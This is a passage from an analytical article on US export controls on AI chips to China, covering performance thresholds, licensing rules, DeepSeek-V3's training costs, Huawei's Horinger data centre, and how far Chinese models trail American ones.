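| Rubin | 140,000 | 4,200 |

Even Rubin would stay below the export threshold of 4,800 if officials counted only its general-purpose cores. FP32 vector performance therefore does not affect which of these chips NVIDIA may sell to China.

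The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower links. A revision in 2023 banned those too. Under the rules of January 2025, a score of 4,800 is enough on its own to require a licence, and a lower-scoring chip can also need one if its performance per square millimetre is too high. NVIDIA's H20, designed for export, scores about 2,400.

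Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best unrestricted chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip exportable under the 2025 rules. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25 percent of the sales, and the gap fell to 3.54-fold. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold.

These ratios depend on the number format. The B300 gets its score from 4-bit arithmetic, and in 8 bits it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H200. The difference is 20 percent in FP32 vector performance. The gap is growing again, since Rubin scores almost nine times as high as the H200.

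### Which rules apply now

Exporters still need a licence to sell H200 chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and may ship at most half as many units to China as to US customers.

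The same rule is stricter for Chinese companies' operations abroad, keeping the presumption that licences for sales to them will be denied. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that sales to these operations need a licence wherever they are.

Until recently, Chinese developers could get around this by renting chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

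### DeepSeek-V3 had fast chips with slow links

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a cluster with almost three times the computing power that the November rule lets a foreign data centre provide without a licence. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the GPU time as follows:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
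| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is the rental value of the final run and, as DeepSeek states, leaves out earlier research and experiments. If those took the share of compute that Cottier and colleagues assumed for other large models, the whole project used $7 million to $22 million worth of GPU time. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, would have cost about $60 million.

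DeepSeek got fewer operations per second out of each chip than Meta did. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to 340 TFLOP/s per GPU, compared with about 400 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even though DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the arithmetic. The run was cheap because it needed less than a tenth as many operations as Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 129.0 for the Llama model.

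The export rules affected how DeepSeek trained the model. Splitting individual matrices across GPUs is slow when the links between the GPUs are slow, so DeepSeek reduced memory use enough to avoid it. Its engineers also wrote a pipeline schedule that runs most of the communication during computation.

The H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 do low-precision matrix arithmetic as fast as H100s. The model is therefore good evidence that a developer can work around a small cluster and slow links between chips, but it provides almost no evidence about working with slow chips.

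### How far behind are Chinese models?

The lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months in data that end in December 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the ECI, below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, which was released that April.

Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Many leading Chinese developers release their models openly, but this is still only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. If ten times the training compute adds 8 points, as it did between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, the gap corresponds to about a tenfold difference in compute.

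Other measures show a smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports about 3 percent in October. These percentages are hard to interpret because test scores converge once the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

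Epoch AI's estimates of training compute make the Chinese results look more impressive. The scores in the table are from the end of 2025.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
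| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within 2.4 points of Grok 4 with less than 1 percent of Grok 4's compute. The three Chinese models in the table used only slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024, yet the newer two score about 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, a gain that extra training compute can't explain. However, the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Grok 3's score is for a version that answers without long reasoning.

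### How much hardware does China have?

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as NVIDIA. In September, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

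Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is an example of a site without the newest chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images and data on Huawei's chip sales. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76 percent as much work as an H100, so the site matches roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

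Huawei's Horinger site has about 5.5 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This share uses Epoch AI's revised estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2; under its earlier, lower estimate, the share was 7 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Horinger is still large compared with what Chinese developers are known to have used, with about 40 times the capacity of DeepSeek-V3's cluster. A developer using the whole site for 90 days at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak could train a model with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 times the compute of Kimi K2 Thinking. In practice, the site probably serves many customers, and Huawei's software still uses its chips less fully.

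Some Chinese developers train on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is plausible.

Two other developers, Moonshot and Z.AI, reportedly expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with Moonshot who say the company's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Neither forecast has been tested yet. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four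 times as large.

### Can methods replace chips?

The lag is small for developers with so little hardware, which suggests that better methods can make up for missing chips. A rough calculation supports this. Effective compute has grown roughly 15- to 50-fold a year. A developer with the same methods as OpenAI but a sixteenth of the compute, roughly the ratio between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, would trail by

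ln(16) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 1.0 year or ln(16) ÷ ln(50) ≈ 0.7 years.

A developer with a hundredth of the compute would trail by 14 to 20 months. Chinese developers trail by seven months on average, which is less than any of these estimates, so they have made up part of the difference in some other way.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the controls can hold China back for long, noting that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery failed to keep the technology from the US and continental Europe. Their argument is about whether China will eventually get comparable chips, not whether a developer can do without them.

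Others point out that Chinese developers have been very efficient for at least two years, yet were still behind at every point in Epoch AI's data. These developers also keep paying for scarce NVIDIA chips, at home and abroad, which would make little sense if efficient methods could fully replace them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that China's chip shortage will get worse because demand for compute is growing so fast. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and help its developers catch up. It therefore argues for keeping the controls.

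### What blurs the experiment

A clean experiment would need one group of developers with the newest chips and one without. Many Chinese developers had at least some of them:

- **Stockpiles.** Companies could legally buy A800s and H800s until the 2023 revision, and those chips kept working afterwards.
- **Smuggling.** Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, about as many as Huawei has at Horinger.
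- **Rented data centres.** Before November 2026, a Chinese company could use NVIDIA chips in another country without importing them. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

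Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to account for. DeepSeek legitimately distilled its own R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3.

If a Chinese model is distilled from a stronger American one, some of its ability comes from compute that an American company paid for, and estimates of the Chinese model's training compute leave that out. Distillation would produce the pattern that both sides cite, because the student needs far less compute than its teacher but can't be trained until the teacher exists, so it stays slightly behind. Nobody has measured how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that better safeguards against it were partly responsible for Z.AI's delay, which suggests that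 it matters.

Epoch AI's comparison also lacks a baseline because it starts in 2023, after the first export controls, so it can't show whether the controls increased the lag. Chinese and American developers may also differ in funding, staff and data, any of which could cause a lag.

### How strong is the case for compute?

The Chinese record is only moderate evidence that compute plays a causal role. A developer can come close to the leader with a small fraction of its compute, as Chinese developers did. No developer short of chips has yet taken the lead on the ECI, which is consistent with compute helping a developer get ahead, but also with other explanations.

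The evidence is more about total compute than the speed of each chip. Huawei's 910C is only about a quarter slower than an H100, and a developer can make up for that with more chips, more power and better networking. China's bigger problem is that it has too few chips.

The November rule takes rented chips away from companies that already depend on them, which would make it a better test of whether compute matters if nothing else were changing. But American companies are also making distillation harder, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports. If Moonshot's releases slow in 2027, either change could be the cause.
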